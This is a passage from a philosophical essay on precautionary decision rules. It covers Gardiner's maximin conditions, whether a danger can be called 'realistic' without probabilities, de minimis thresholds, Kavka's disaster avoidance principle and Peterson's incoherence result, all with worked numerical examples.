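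Gardiner holds that the dispute over climate policy is about whether the principle's conditions are met, for example about which outcomes are unacceptable, and not about the principle itself. This fits Lomborg, who objects that the cost of cutting emissions matters more than it seems. It would also fit a sceptic who called catastrophic warming a fantasy. But Harsanyi would reject the principle itself, however poor the evidence was, because he thinks a rational person always has probabilities to use.

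It is also disputed whether a cautious climate policy can guarantee a tolerable minimum. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) argue in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* that nobody knows in enough detail what a carbon-free global energy system would look like, or how to build one in time. A government that tries may drive polluting industries abroad or lose power to opponents who abandon climate policy, and some of the measures may themselves carry catastrophic risks. Cutting emissions could mean any of many policies with very different worst cases, whereas Rawls's parties choose between well-defined principles.

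Gardiner could answer that this, too, is a dispute about whether his conditions are met. That would be consistent, but it makes the principle much less helpful. Steigleder and colleagues observe that precautionary principles are attractive partly because they seem to spare us a difficult weighing of risks. If we have to compare the dangers of many climate policies before we know whether Gardiner's principle applies, we have already done much of that weighing.

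A related difficulty is deciding whose gains count. The philosopher Henry Shue, who also adapted Rawls's argument to climate policy, recognised that people living now would pay for rapid emissions cuts, while a catastrophe would harm people living later. In Rawls's thought experiment, by contrast, one person gives up possible gains to protect herself. Present generations may care a lot about cheap energy, so for Shue's purposes the small-gains condition has to be a moral claim about what they may fairly insist on keeping.

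### What if people care about the gains?

Clarke thinks the principle's main weakness is that it seldom applies, mostly because of the small-gains condition. His example is genetically modified crops, which supporters hope will give the world a secure food supply. Opponents, who often appeal to the precautionary principle, argue that the crops probably won't provide food security, that there are other ways to achieve it, and that the dangers are greater than supporters admit. They don't claim that food security is unimportant.

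Gardiner anticipated the example and suggested that these arguments can be read as being about whether the small-gains condition holds. Clarke finds this implausible, because people who take such trouble to show that modified crops aren't needed for food security obviously care about food security.

Part of Gardiner's reply survives this criticism. The small-gains condition concerns what the chooser could gain above the guaranteed minimum, not how much she values the goal. If ordinary crops would feed everyone, modified crops would add little, however much people value food security. So the argument that food security can be achieved in other ways is relevant to the condition.

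The argument that modified crops probably won't provide food security is different, because if they did provide it and nothing else could, the gain would be enormous. Calling this gain small because it is unlikely means multiplying its value by its probability, as an expected-utility maximiser would. On this reading, the small-gains condition relies on a likelihood judgment about the benefits, even if nobody has estimated the probability of the harm. Gardiner can avoid this by considering only the size of the gain, but then his principle does not apply to modified crops unless there is another way to secure the food supply.

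Bognar (2011), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Climate Change Policy?*, proposes basing precaution on a different principle, drawn from prioritarianism. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. Unlike maximin, this view does not give all the weight to the worst case, so it can apply when the possible gains are large.

A simple way to apply the idea to an uncertain choice is to take the square root of people's welfare in each state before averaging. Suppose a risky policy gives everyone a welfare of 100 if things go well and 1 if they go badly, while a cautious policy gives everyone 49. If p is the probability that things go badly, the risky policy is worth 10 − 9p and the cautious one 7, so caution is better when p is above one third. Without the square roots, caution is better only when p is above about 0.52. Like Buchak's weighting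 of bad outcomes, this method can justify caution when people care about the gains, but it requires probabilities.

### Does precaution have a core at all?

Gardiner claims that his principle matches our intuitions in core cases of precaution. Thalos (2009), in *There is no core to precaution*, denies that any single decision rule could capture them. She gives examples of practices in navigation, which she thinks together match the intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does. Different practices are appropriate at different stages, from first facing a problem to resolving it, and she argues that it makes no sense to rank them from weak to strong. If she is right, Gardiner could not have found a core halfway along such a scale.

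The captain of a ship in fog might post a lookout to gather information, check the lifeboats in case of an accident, and slow down to make a collision less likely. Reducing the likelihood of harm is one of the most common kinds of precaution, but maximin cannot explain why it is sensible. A collision may still occur at the lower speed. If it would be just as bad, the worst outcome of slowing down is a collision after a longer voyage, which is slightly worse than a collision at full speed, so maximin requires the captain to keep going fast.

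Gardiner's conditions prevent this bad advice, because the guaranteed minimum is a collision and the captain cares very much about avoiding one. His principle then gives the captain no advice. That is better than advising him to speed, but it means the principle doesn't cover precautions that make a disaster less likely without ruling it out, and most precautions are like this.

Even without probabilities, people can disagree about which option is cautious. In an example from Hansson, reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lake seems to be dying and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would help. The chemical would harm animals that drink from the lake, though this harm is less serious than the lake's death.

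| | The chemical saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin selects doing nothing, because −12 is better than −17. Minimax regret selects adding the chemical, because its maximum regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case, so he prefers maximin, but other defenders of precaution prefer minimax regret. Gardiner's principle does not apply here, because the guaranteed minimum is a dead lake.

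Thalos's objection refutes the claim that Gardiner's principle captures all of precaution. It is weaker against the more modest claim that maximin is a reasonable rule whenever all four of his conditions hold. The captain and lake cases both fail the small-gains condition, so they are not counterexamples to that claim. The modest claim depends on whether anyone can apply the realism condition without first judging how likely an outcome is.

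## Can an outcome be called realistic without judging how likely it is?

Gardiner's realism condition is hard to combine with the knowledge condition. If "realistic" means "probable enough", a chooser needs some knowledge of the probabilities to apply the realism condition, but under the knowledge condition she lacks that knowledge. If "realistic" means something else, defenders of the realism condition have to explain what it means.

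"Realistic" can mean "probable enough" without immediate contradiction, because a chooser can know that a danger's probability is above a low cut-off without knowing how far above. Suppose she ignores any danger less probable than one in a million, and caution has the higher expected utility only if the danger's probability is above one in a thousand. Her evidence puts that probability somewhere between one in 100,000 and one in ten. The danger is then realistic, but she can't tell whether caution has the higher expected utility, so she still has a use for maximin. The unexploded shell in the garden is a case of this kind.

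Many dangers don't fit this pattern, because the evidence sets no lower limit on their probability. If the probability could be anything from zero to one in ten, the chooser needs a policy about the burden of proof. If she counts a danger as realistic until evidence shows that it is too improbable, she will include every imagined danger that nobody has refuted. If she waits for evidence that it is probable enough, she will exclude new dangers that nobody has had time to study.

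### Full control or no influence

The choice of policy matters more under maximin than under most rules, because a state on the list can determine the decision by itself, while a state off the list has no effect. Suppose a council can build houses on a hill, with a utility of 9, or on more convenient land beside a river, with a utility of 10 unless a flood destroys them and −1,000 if one does. Maximin selects the hill if the flood counts as realistic and the riverside if it doesn't. One new measurement can therefore reverse the decision by moving the flood from just below the threshold for being realistic to just above it. While the flood stays above the threshold, further evidence about its probability has no effect on the decision.

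Expected utility changes more gradually with the probability of a flood. If that probability is p, the riverside's expected utility is 10 − 1,010p, which equals the hill's when p is 1 in 1,010. We can use this to calculate how much expected utility the council loses by drawing the line in different places.

| Cut-off for "realistic" | Expected utility of the riverside at the cut-off | Expected utility of the hill | Cost of maximin's choice near the cut-off |
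|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 9.999 | 9 | About 1, just above the cut-off |
| 1 in 1,010 | 9 | 9 | Almost nothing |
| 1 in 100 | −0.1 | 9 | About 9, just below the cut-off |

The jump is harmless only when the cut-off equals the break-even probability. That probability changes with the size of the possible gains and losses, so no fixed cut-off can match it in every choice. A council that adjusted the cut-off to match each time would just be maximising expected utility.

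Gardiner could reply that a very low cut-off leads mainly to excessive caution, which sacrifices little when the small-gains condition holds. In the first row of the table, the council gives up at most 1. This is a reasonable defence for a single decision, although small losses add up for a society that faces many dangers.

### Is a realistic outcome one that is probable enough?

The simplest account is still that an outcome is realistic if its probability is above some cut-off. Carter and Peterson (2014), in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, start from the widely held view that any reasonable precautionary principle needs a de minimis threshold. Without one, regulators would have to act against a food additive with a one-in-19-billion lifetime risk of causing cancer. Applying the threshold doesn't require recorded frequencies, since the probability can be the opinion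 of the relevant experts.

However, a low estimate can be untrustworthy. Suppose a toxicologist puts the chance that a substance will give someone cancer at one in a billion, but there is only a 1% chance that this estimate is correct. Carter and Peterson call the one in a billion a first-order probability and the 1% a second-order probability. They think it would be ridiculous to dismiss the danger, because the true figure could be much higher. Yet multiplying the two numbers gives one in 100 billion, so the danger seems to shrink as the estimate becomes less reliable. Multiplying the 1% by the probability that the substance is safe makes the substance look less safe, as it should, but they can find no principled reason for choosing that calculation over the first.

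Both calculations leave something out. The first gives a chance of cancer of one in 100 billion, and the second gives a chance of no cancer of about 1%. These ought to add up to 100%. The missing 99% is the case in which the toxicologist is wrong. If q is the probability that the estimate p is correct, and r is the chance of cancer if it is not, the overall chance is:

qp + (1 − q)r

If r is one in a thousand, the overall chance is also about one in a thousand. If r is one in a trillion, the overall chance is about one in 90 billion. Distrusting an estimate can therefore make a danger look larger or smaller, depending on what we expect if the estimate is wrong. The danger will usually look larger if the estimate was reassuring and smaller if it was alarming.

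This solution requires a value for r, but the knowledge condition is meant for people who can't supply one. If r could be anything from 0 to 1, the overall chance is between one in 100 billion and 99%, and any sensible cut-off falls inside that range.

Some defenders of precaution reply that multiplying is correct as long as we hold the outcome fixed. Suppose the worst realistic rise in sea level this century is two metres. The weaker the evidence for a two-metre rise, the less seriously we should take it. This is true when the evidence is a reason for alarm. But in Carter and Peterson's example the outcome, cancer, is already fixed, and the concern is that its probability may be higher than estimated. The reply also starts from a worst case already judged realistic, although the de minimis threshold was supposed to determine which cases are realistic.

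Officials could avoid combining the two probabilities by setting a separate cut-off for each. They might ignore a danger if its estimated probability is below one in a million and they are at least 95% sure of the estimate. They would ignore a danger estimated at just under one in a million with 95% confidence, but not one estimated at one in a trillion with 94.9% confidence. Carter and Peterson object that such a small difference in confidence should not outweigh such a large difference in probability. Under maximin, that difference in confidence could determine which option officials choose.

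It is also hard to say where a cut-off should be. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, discuss several suggestions that Peterson had criticised in earlier work. Any precise number seems arbitrary, since nobody can explain why we may ignore a risk of one in a million but not a risk of 1.00001 in a million. Another suggestion is to ignore risks no greater than those that occur naturally, but some natural risks, such as the radioactive gas radon, are serious. A third is to ignore harms that scientists could never detect, but whether they can detect a harm depends on how common it already is. If a substance adds half a percentage point to people's chance of dying in a particular way, scientists can easily detect the extra deaths when almost nobody else dies that way, but cannot tell them from random variation when 10% do.

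Peterson concluded that the cut-off is vague, with clear cases on either side. That seems to fit how people talk about negligible risks, but it is awkward for maximin, because each state has to be either included or excluded.

### Could "realistic" mean a different kind of evidence?

In *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action* (2015), Henry Shue offers a test that uses facts about causes in place of a probability. Under this test, people ought to act against a danger when the possible losses are massive, the costs of prevention are not excessive, and the danger has what he calls "threshold likelihood". A danger has threshold likelihood if scientists understand the mechanism that would bring it about and can see that the conditions for it are building up.

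Shue's example is the West Antarctic ice sheet. In 1978 the glaciologist J. H. Mercer suggested that its melting would probably be the first disastrous result of continued fossil fuel use. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did not consider a collapse likely in the 21st century. Research published in 2014 found that the collapse was already irreversible, although it would probably take two or three centuries. The last chance to prevent a disaster can thus pass long before the disaster happens, and a government that waits for a reliable probability may miss that chance. Shue also stresses that an unknown probability is not necessarily small.

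This is a good reason to take some dangers seriously without a number. But Shue's test still depends on likelihood. It requires the likelihood of the losses to be "significant", and he describes it as ignoring probability only beyond "a certain minimal level of likelihood". The facts he mentions don't by themselves show that a danger reaches that level. If water is rising behind a dam, the dam is more likely to fail this week than last week, but the chance may have risen only from one in a trillion to one in a billion.

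Shue's test is also meant to be sufficient but not necessary for action, so a danger that fails it may still be realistic. For example, people were inhaling asbestos long before anyone had proved that it caused lung disease. Maximin requires a test that can also rule out unrealistic outcomes, which Shue's test cannot do.

David Resnik separates realism from probability more sharply. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks we should take reasonable measures against threats that are serious and plausible. He counts a threat as plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, which may rest on its coherence, its explanatory power, or its similarity to past events. In his view, we can accept a threat as plausible even if we think it is almost impossible that it will happen.

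Resnik's distinction makes sense, because a scientist can find every step in a proposed chain of events sound and still think the chain will almost certainly never happen. His own principle can also safely admit such threats, because it requires a reasonable response to be proportional to the threat and cost-effective. Maximin does not adjust its response in this way, so if an almost impossible threat got onto the list, it could decide the choice as completely as a probable one.

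Some tests for whether an outcome is realistic admit outcomes that hardly anyone would pay to insure against, such as damage from a falling satellite. Engineers know how satellites come down, pieces have hit the ground before, and the number in orbit is growing. So a homeowner who applied Shue's test for threshold likelihood, or Resnik's test for plausibility, would have to call such damage realistic. Under Gardiner's principle, she should then buy insurance against it if she couldn't estimate its probability, the premium was small, and the loss would be unacceptable.

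### Is it enough to be consistent with what we know?

Some philosophers of science study possibility in its own right. In *What's the worst case?* (2010), Gregor Betz asks how scientists can justify predictions about what is possible, and identify the worst case, when they cannot reliably use probabilities to describe a system such as the global climate.

They face a dilemma, which Betz describes as a choice between modal inductivism and modal falsificationism. An inductivist accepts that an outcome is possible only after showing that it is consistent with what we know. A falsificationist accepts that it is possible until someone shows it to be inconsistent with what we know. The probability cut-off raised the same problem about the burden of proof. The inductivist may overlook disasters that nobody has managed to check, while the falsificationist's worst case depends on what people can imagine.

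Betz responds by distinguishing several kinds of possibility. Scientists can report which outcomes they have shown to be consistent with their knowledge, which they have ruled out, and which someone has merely put forward. He thinks all of these reports are relevant to policy. He calls an outcome a "real possibility" only if it is consistent with our knowledge and we already know everything we could about the matter. Few of the dangers for which people want a precautionary principle would meet this standard, because we rarely know that much about them. Betz's categories help scientists report uncertainty honestly, but someone applying maximin still has to choose which categories of outcome go on her list.

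In *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, Katzav makes a more recent argument for possibilities over probabilities. One example is the collapse of the large system of currents that carries warm water north through the Atlantic. Climate models from around 2010 could simulate a collapse this century only if researchers added about ten times as much fresh water as the best estimates of what had caused past collapses. Nobody had a well-supported estimate of how this flaw affected the models' predictions, so even if most models showed no collapse, that was not a reliable reason to call one improbable. But Katzav thinks it would have been irresponsible to ignore the possibility.

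Katzav counts an outcome as possible if it is consistent with knowledge that approximates the basic way things are. This is easier to check than consistency with everything we know, and it rules out outcomes that conflict with well-established science. He has shown that we can have good reason to list an outcome as possible without having a probability for it. But maximin needs a stricter test, because this one leaves far too many outcomes on the list, including falling satellites and plane crashes.

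### A threshold first and a sliding standard afterwards

Some defenders of precaution try to combine the two approaches. They first ask whether there is enough evidence to treat a danger as a real possibility. If there is not, they ignore it, however terrible it would be. On this view, the fear that 5G phone networks will damage people's health does not justify precautions, because it has no credible scientific basis. Among dangers that pass this test, the worse the danger, the less evidence they require before acting.

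These defenders also reinterpret the knowledge condition. They argue that if we can recognise something as a real possibility, we must have some evidence for it, which we could in principle express as a probability, even if only as a wide range. So they think the condition should require probabilities to be unclear rather than absent. Scientists can apply the threshold without calculating anything, by asking whether they understand the mechanism, whether independent lines of evidence agree, and whether anything similar has happened before.

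This is the most workable of the proposals. It removes the apparent contradiction between the two conditions, but does so by making realism depend on likelihood. Applying the threshold means judging whether the evidence makes the danger probable enough to consider, and facts about mechanisms and precedents are used to make that judgment.

The sliding standard resembles the break-even probability, which also falls as the possible loss grows, but the two diverge when the loss is large enough. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, the possible gain is 1 and the possible loss is ten million. The break-even probability is then about one in ten million. A danger with a probability of one in two million falls below the threshold, so the chooser ignores it, although taking the risk has an expected utility of about −4. Defenders of this approach accept such results in order to exclude fantasies.

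Another difficulty with sliding standards, Carter and Peterson point out, is that people disagree about how bad a given harm would be. An environmental regulator may regard the extinction of a salmon species in Alaska as a severe loss, while a construction company that wants to build there may not. If the standard of evidence drops whenever anyone regards the damage as severe, it will be low in almost every case.

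A sliding standard does not fit easily with maximin either. Those who combine the two approaches also want stronger precautions against more plausible threats. Maximin cannot make that adjustment because it gives every outcome on the list the same standing.

### Can membership of the list come in degrees?

A recent proposal from economics would remove the sharp boundary between possible and impossible states. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, observe that decision theory does not explain how anyone should decide which states are possible. They say that telling a decision maker to choose a "realistic" set of states "just transfers vagueness" from one word to another. Manski had earlier looked up "credible" in the Oxford English Dictionary and found that its definition led to "believable", whose definition led back to "credible".

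They suggest giving each state a degree of membership between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the state is impossible. Unlike probabilities, these degrees need not add up to one, so someone can raise one state's degree without lowering any other's. A climate planner could give a different degree to each climate model, and some membership to the possibility that none of them is correct.

Dominitz and Manski ask whether familiar decision rules still work if we multiply every payoff by the membership of its state. Maximin does not. Suppose option A yields 10 and option B yields 2 in a state with full membership, and both yield 50 in a state with membership 0. Multiplying turns both 50s into 0, so each option's worst payoff is 0 and maximin ranks them equally, even though A yields more in the state with full membership.

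| | Payoff × membership in the possible state | Payoff × membership in the impossible state | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 × 1 = 10 | 50 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 × 1 = 2 | 50 × 0 = 0 | 0 |

A is clearly better, but the rule ranks the two options equally because of a state that cannot occur. Every option scores 0 whenever all the payoffs are positive and at least one state has zero membership.

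Leaving out the impossible states doesn't fix the weighted rule. Suppose the second state has a membership of 0.01, and B yields 60 there instead of 50. A's lowest score is then 0.5 and B's is 0.6, so the rule selects B because of a state that is barely on the list. If we subtract 100 from every payoff, the lowest scores become −90 for A and −98 for B, and the rule selects A. Subtracting the same amount from every payoff shouldn't change the choice, since the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, and under ordinary maximin it doesn't.

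Minimax regret works better because regret has a natural zero. The chooser has no regret if she picked the best option for the state that occurs. In the council's choice, suppose the state without a flood has full membership and the flood has membership m. The largest regret, weighted by membership, is 1,009m for the riverside and 1 for the hill, so the council should build on the hill if m is above 1/1,009.

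Expected utility gives the same threshold, favouring the hill when the odds of a flood, p/(1 − p), are above 1/1,009. Whenever a choice has two options and two states, one good and one bad, the ratio of the states' degrees of membership affects the decision exactly as the odds would. With more states the rules can differ, because minimax regret depends only on the largest weighted regret, while expected utility sums over all the states. Dominitz and Manski insist that the concepts are different, since a probability concerns which state on the list is the true one and a degree of membership concerns what belongs on the list. But a council that sets m at 0.01 rather than 0.0001 needs a reason, and it is hard to think of one unrelated to how likely a flood is. Dominitz and Manski plan to investigate whether people who make real decisions find degrees of membership useful.

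The proposal also gives weight to harms that nobody has thought of, such as any that might follow from releasing Hansson's earthworm. Suppose that, over the known states, a risky policy has a largest weighted regret of 2 and a safe policy one of 5. The planner believes that in some unforeseen state the safe policy would never be worse and might be up to 40 better. If she gives the unforeseen state a membership of 0.1, the risky policy's largest regret rises to 4, and she should still choose the risky policy. If she gives it a membership of 0.2, that regret rises to 8, and she should choose the safe policy. A realism condition that admits only identified dangers would exclude unforeseen harms.

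### Does ignoring an outcome mean treating it as improbable?

A council that leaves the flood off its list will build beside the river however much damage a flood would do. Someone who assumed the council was maximising expected utility would conclude that it gave the flood a probability below the break-even point. That point falls towards zero as the possible damage grows, so only a probability of zero fits the whole policy. This is Harsanyi's objection in reverse, since the council acts as if an unrealistic disaster were certain not to happen.

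The council can soften this policy slightly. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* considers two actions that are equally good in every state except one, which the chooser is ignoring. In that state, one action yields 1 and the other −1. If she ignores it completely, she has no reason to prefer the better action. Smith suggests using the ignored state only to break ties. The chooser then acts as if the state were possible but never probable enough to outweigh anything else.

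Like Harsanyi's objection, this shows how she chooses but not what she believes. Smith's own theory shows how someone could ignore an outcome without judging it improbable. He proposes ignoring highly abnormal outcomes, meaning those that would need much more explanation than their absence. Suppose we know only that building materials sometimes release radon, usually in very small amounts. A sample that releases a lot would be unusual but would need no special explanation, so we should not ignore the possibility. If someone has tested the sample thoroughly and found it safe, a high level would need explaining, and we may be entitled to ignore that possibility.

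Smith uses abnormality to decide which states to include when calculating expected utility, but it would work less well as a realism condition for maximin. If someone draws one ticket at random from a trillion, no particular result would need special explanation. A disaster that depended on a single ticket would therefore count as realistic, and maximin would require us to avoid it even if that meant giving up every other benefit. Gardiner's remaining conditions would limit this problem, but a realism condition should itself exclude a loss that improbable.

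### Splitting a scenario

How finely the chooser describes a disaster can also affect whether it counts as realistic. Suppose engineers identify 20 ways in which a dam could fail, each with a probability of one in five million, and no two can happen together. If an outcome must have a probability of at least one in a million to count as realistic, none of the 20 is realistic. But the probability that the dam will fail in one of these ways is one in 250,000, so "the dam fails" is realistic.

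Ordinary maximin doesn't have this problem, because splitting rain into "a little" and "a lot" doesn't change the worst outcome of leaving an umbrella at home. Adding a probability cut-off removes this advantage. The natural solution is to apply the cut-off to the total probability that an option will lead to an unacceptable outcome. This works, but it requires an estimate that covers every way the option could lead to such an outcome, and most people don't have one when they want to use maximin.

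Lundgren and Stefánsson raise a similar problem about populations. Suppose, for example, that a chemical gives each person a one-in-100-million chance of dying, and 500,000 towns of 1,000 people each decide whether to allow it. The chance of a death in any one town is about one in 100,000, which every town might reasonably ignore. But if they all allow it, the chance of at least one death across all the towns is over 99%. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that the decision should take in the whole population, including people exposed in the future, but that nobody can make the necessary predictions. They conclude that we should abandon de minimis thresholds.

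Other accounts of realism vary in how well they handle splitting. An account based on consistency handles it well, because if "the dam fails" is consistent with what we know, at least one specific way for it to fail must be consistent too. Smith's account also handles it well, because a disaster needs no more explanation than the least abnormal way in which it could happen. Resnik's criteria are more vulnerable. "Heavy rain will wash timber into the spillway, send water over the top of the dam and carry away its earth wall" may sound more plausible than "the dam will fail". The longer story explains more, but it is less probable, since the dam could fail in other ways. Someone who judges realism by the quality of an explanation may therefore admit a detailed scenario while excluding the broader one that includes it.

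### Do comparisons remain?

A test without a probability cut-off may still compare possibilities. Katzav thinks scientists should sometimes rank possibilities by how remote they are, and Smith's theory ranks them by how abnormal they are. Neither ranking has to match a ranking by likelihood. On Smith's account, a one-in-a-trillion lottery win is less abnormal than a high radon reading from a sample that has passed a thorough test, although the reading may be far more probable. Someone can therefore apply such a test without judging how likely the possibilities are, even relative to each other.

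It is harder to defend the test for realism without judging likelihood. Suppose two disasters would be equally bad and equally costly to prevent, and a council finds that only the less likely one passes its test. Residents would reasonably want to know why the council was protecting them from the smaller danger. If it replied that the other disaster was more remote or would need more explanation, they could ask why that should matter to the people who might die. The most convincing answer would be that remote or abnormal events seldom happen, but that is a claim about likelihood, and the council knows that in this case the disaster it excluded is the more likely one.

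A use-by date on food works in a similar way. A shopper can check the date and throw the food away without any opinion about her chance of falling ill. But whoever set the date needed some view about how that chance increases with time. Otherwise, the shopper would have no reason to follow the date.

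## What can maximin say when every option could end in catastrophe?

Rawls's unacceptability condition assumes that only the rejected options have intolerable outcomes, so the chooser can avoid them, but sometimes every option has one. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, imagines a leaking nuclear power plant whose security service is considering two repairs, X and Y. Either could kill the ten-person repair team. Suppose the service thinks X is about twice as likely to do so.

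Maximin ranks the repairs equally because they have the same worst outcome. Comparing the next-worst outcomes doesn't break the tie, since each repair's only other outcome is that the team survives and fixes the leak. Suppose that Y needs an eleventh person. Maximin then selects X, the more dangerous repair, because ten deaths are slightly better than eleven. Gardiner's principle avoids this bad result, but only because it yields no recommendation at all, as with the captain in fog. The service still has to choose, and so do governments facing larger decisions, such as whether to pause AI development, where people fear that either choice could lead to catastrophe.

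### Kavka's disaster avoidance principle

In 1980 the philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed a rule for such cases while analysing Cold War nuclear deterrence. If a superpower keeps its nuclear weapons and threatens to retaliate, nuclear war may result. If it disarms, its rival may dominate the world. Kavka thought nuclear war was the worse disaster but domination the more likely one. Maximin favours disarmament because domination is better than nuclear war, and it would do so even if war were very unlikely and domination almost certain. Expected utility takes likelihood into account, but calculating it requires figures that nobody had.

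Kavka thought neither rule suited the problem. Under his alternative, the disaster avoidance principle, the chooser picks the option with the smallest chance of disaster. She needs to know which option that is, but not how large the chances are.

Like Rawls, Kavka attached conditions to his rule. The chooser must have no reliable numbers for probabilities or utilities but be able to rank the disasters by likelihood. All the disasters must be extremely bad and of roughly the same order of magnitude, and the other outcomes must differ little by comparison. The chances of disaster must be neither negligible nor nearly equal, and the worse disaster must not be very likely. The choice must also be a single one, not part of a series.

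| | Rawls's conditions for maximin | Kavka's conditions for disaster avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihoods | Unknown, or too insecure to rely on | No reliable numbers, but a known ranking |
| Gains | The chooser cares little for gains above the guaranteed minimum | Differences between non-disastrous outcomes are small compared with the disasters |
| Bad outcomes | Only the rejected options have intolerable ones | Every option may end in a disaster of roughly similar size |

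In both lists, the conditions on gains keep ordinary benefits from mattering much. The main difference is that Kavka's chooser openly judges likelihoods. She needs a cut-off to say that a disaster's chance is not negligible, and she has to compare chances to say which disaster is more likely.

In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka relies on similarly loose judgments to argue that a nation may be right to intend a retaliation that would be wrong to carry out. His argument applies when the intention "would very likely deter the offense" and the amounts and probabilities of harm substantially favour having it. He allows that a great deal can be at stake even when nobody can calculate reliable expected utilities.

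### When is a ranking enough?

If the disasters are equally bad and the options are otherwise alike, it is enough to rank the options by how likely they are to end in disaster. The security service can choose Y over X, which would be just as deadly, without knowing whether the chances are 20% for Y and 40% for X or 2% and 4%.

When one disaster is worse than the other, knowing which is more likely may not be enough to choose between the options. Let p be the chance of war under deterrence and q the chance of domination after disarmament, and suppose that war would be k times as bad as domination. If nothing else matters, deterrence has the smaller expected loss when q is more than k times p. If k is three, for example, domination after disarmament must be more than three times as likely as war under deterrence.

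This helps to explain why Kavka wanted the worse disaster not to be very likely. If the chance of war is 40%, domination can be at most two and a half times as likely, because no probability exceeds 100%. If war were three times as bad as domination, deterrence would then always have the larger expected loss.

Kavka could reply, correctly, that nobody can measure the badness of war and domination precisely enough to call one three times as bad as the other. But the same imprecision makes it harder to justify choosing by likelihood alone. If war might be from one to ten times as bad as domination, and domination is only twice as likely, it isn't clear which option to choose. The principle is most convincing when the difference in likelihood is plainly larger than the difference in badness.

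People can also disagree about which outcomes to rank. The philosopher Douglas Lackey applied a disaster avoidance principle to American nuclear policy and favoured disarmament, which he thought would reduce the chance of nuclear war. By his utilitarian calculation, deterrence would have to make nuclear war fifteen times less likely than unilateral disarmament would to be the better choice, and he did not believe it did. Lackey compared the chance of nuclear war under both policies, whereas Kavka compared the chance of war under one with the chance of domination under the other.

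### Where does the ranking come from?

Someone can be sure that one outcome is at least as likely as another without knowing how likely either is. Suppose a walker has no idea how thick the ice on a lake is. She still knows that crossing it twice is at least as likely to drown her as crossing it once, because if the ice breaks on the first crossing, both plans fail. This ranking follows from logic alone, but it establishes only that two crossings are no safer than one. To conclude that they are more dangerous, she must think that the ice could break on the second crossing after holding on the first.

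We usually need evidence to compare disasters. In *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, Rendall (2017) discusses Manson's argument that cutting carbon emissions might also end in catastrophe. He accepts that either raising or cutting emissions could leave future people permanently impoverished, but thinks raising them is much more likely to do so. Scientists have a well-developed account of how greenhouse gases warm the planet and evidence that higher concentrations are more dangerous than lower ones, while Manson's story has no comparable support.

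The economist William Nordhaus warned that attaching infinite weight to existential risks could make it rational to start wars to prevent barely visible shifts in power far in the future. Rendall, who like Broome counts extinction as a finite loss, answers that probabilities still matter and that starting a preventive war is often more dangerous than not starting one.

Rendall adds that for most actions that might conceivably end in catastrophe, we have no more reason to think acting is riskier than to think abstaining is. This could mean that we judge the two risks equal or that we can't rank them. If we judge them equal, making one option slightly safer should settle the choice, but if we can't rank them, it may leave us as unsure as before. Inferring that the risks are equal because we have no reason to rank them would rely on the principle of insufficient reason again. A chooser who rejects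 that principle and has no ranking cannot use disaster avoidance.

### Peterson's impossibility result

Martin Peterson's *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006) suggests that even when a ranking is available, choosing by the likelihood of catastrophe conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. Peterson assumes that the chooser judges likelihood only qualitatively, for example as "extremely likely". He uses "fatal" only to mark the cut-off at which outcomes are bad enough to call for precaution.

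He proves two results. The first concerns a simple rule that ranks options only by their chance of a fatal outcome, with a lower chance being better. Suppose plan A has a 2% chance of killing a thousand people and a 1% chance of killing a million, while plan B has a 1% chance of killing a thousand and a 2% chance of killing a million. Each plan has a 3% chance of a fatal outcome, so the rule ranks them equally. But A is clearly better, because it is less likely to kill a million people and its total chance of a fatal outcome is the same. The rule therefore conflicts with the requirement that, other things being equal, an option is better if its worse outcomes are less likely. Kavka reduces this problem by considering only disasters of similar size, but a small difference in size should still count when the chances are equal.

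The second result uses a weaker precautionary rule, which Peterson thought no advocate of the precautionary principle could reasonably reject. He shows that a chooser cannot satisfy all four of these conditions:

1. She prefers the option less likely to have a fatal outcome, provided that the fatal outcomes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and the other option is sufficiently more likely to have one.
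2. She accepts some trade-offs. If an option becomes less likely to yield a very good outcome and more likely to yield a merely good one, some non-negligible fall in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for the loss.
3. She never prefers an option to another that does at least as well in every state.
4. Her preferences are complete and consistent, so that she can compare any two options and does not prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

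Boyer-Kassem illustrates the trade-off condition with numbers from the philosopher Daniel Steel, and the same numbers show why the conditions conflict. The fatal outcome has a value of −10.

| | +10 | +5 | −5 | −10 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original option | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Modified option | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% | 0 |

The modified option is less likely to bring the largest gain, but also less likely to be fatal. Someone for whom these changes cancel out finds the two options equally good. But if a 25% chance is sufficiently higher than a 15% chance, the precautionary rule requires her to prefer the modified option, which is inconsistent with finding them equally good.

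The first two conditions in Peterson's proof require judgments about which outcomes are more likely, though the proof does not need the percentages. The third compares outcomes state by state, and the fourth concerns only the structure of preferences. Peterson concluded that the precautionary principle cannot be a rule for choosing actions, though it might still guide what people believe.

The result does not refute maximin, because maximin violates the precautionary rule that the result assumes. The worst outcome is −10 for both options in the table, so maximin ranks them equally however likely that outcome is. Peterson was therefore wrong to think that no advocate of precaution could reject his rule, since some interpret precaution as maximin. But when every option could be fatal, rejecting the rule means ignoring which option is more likely to be fatal. Anyone who gives up maximin for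 that reason and adopts a rule like Kavka's has to respond to Peterson's result.

### Does the result show that precaution is incoherent?

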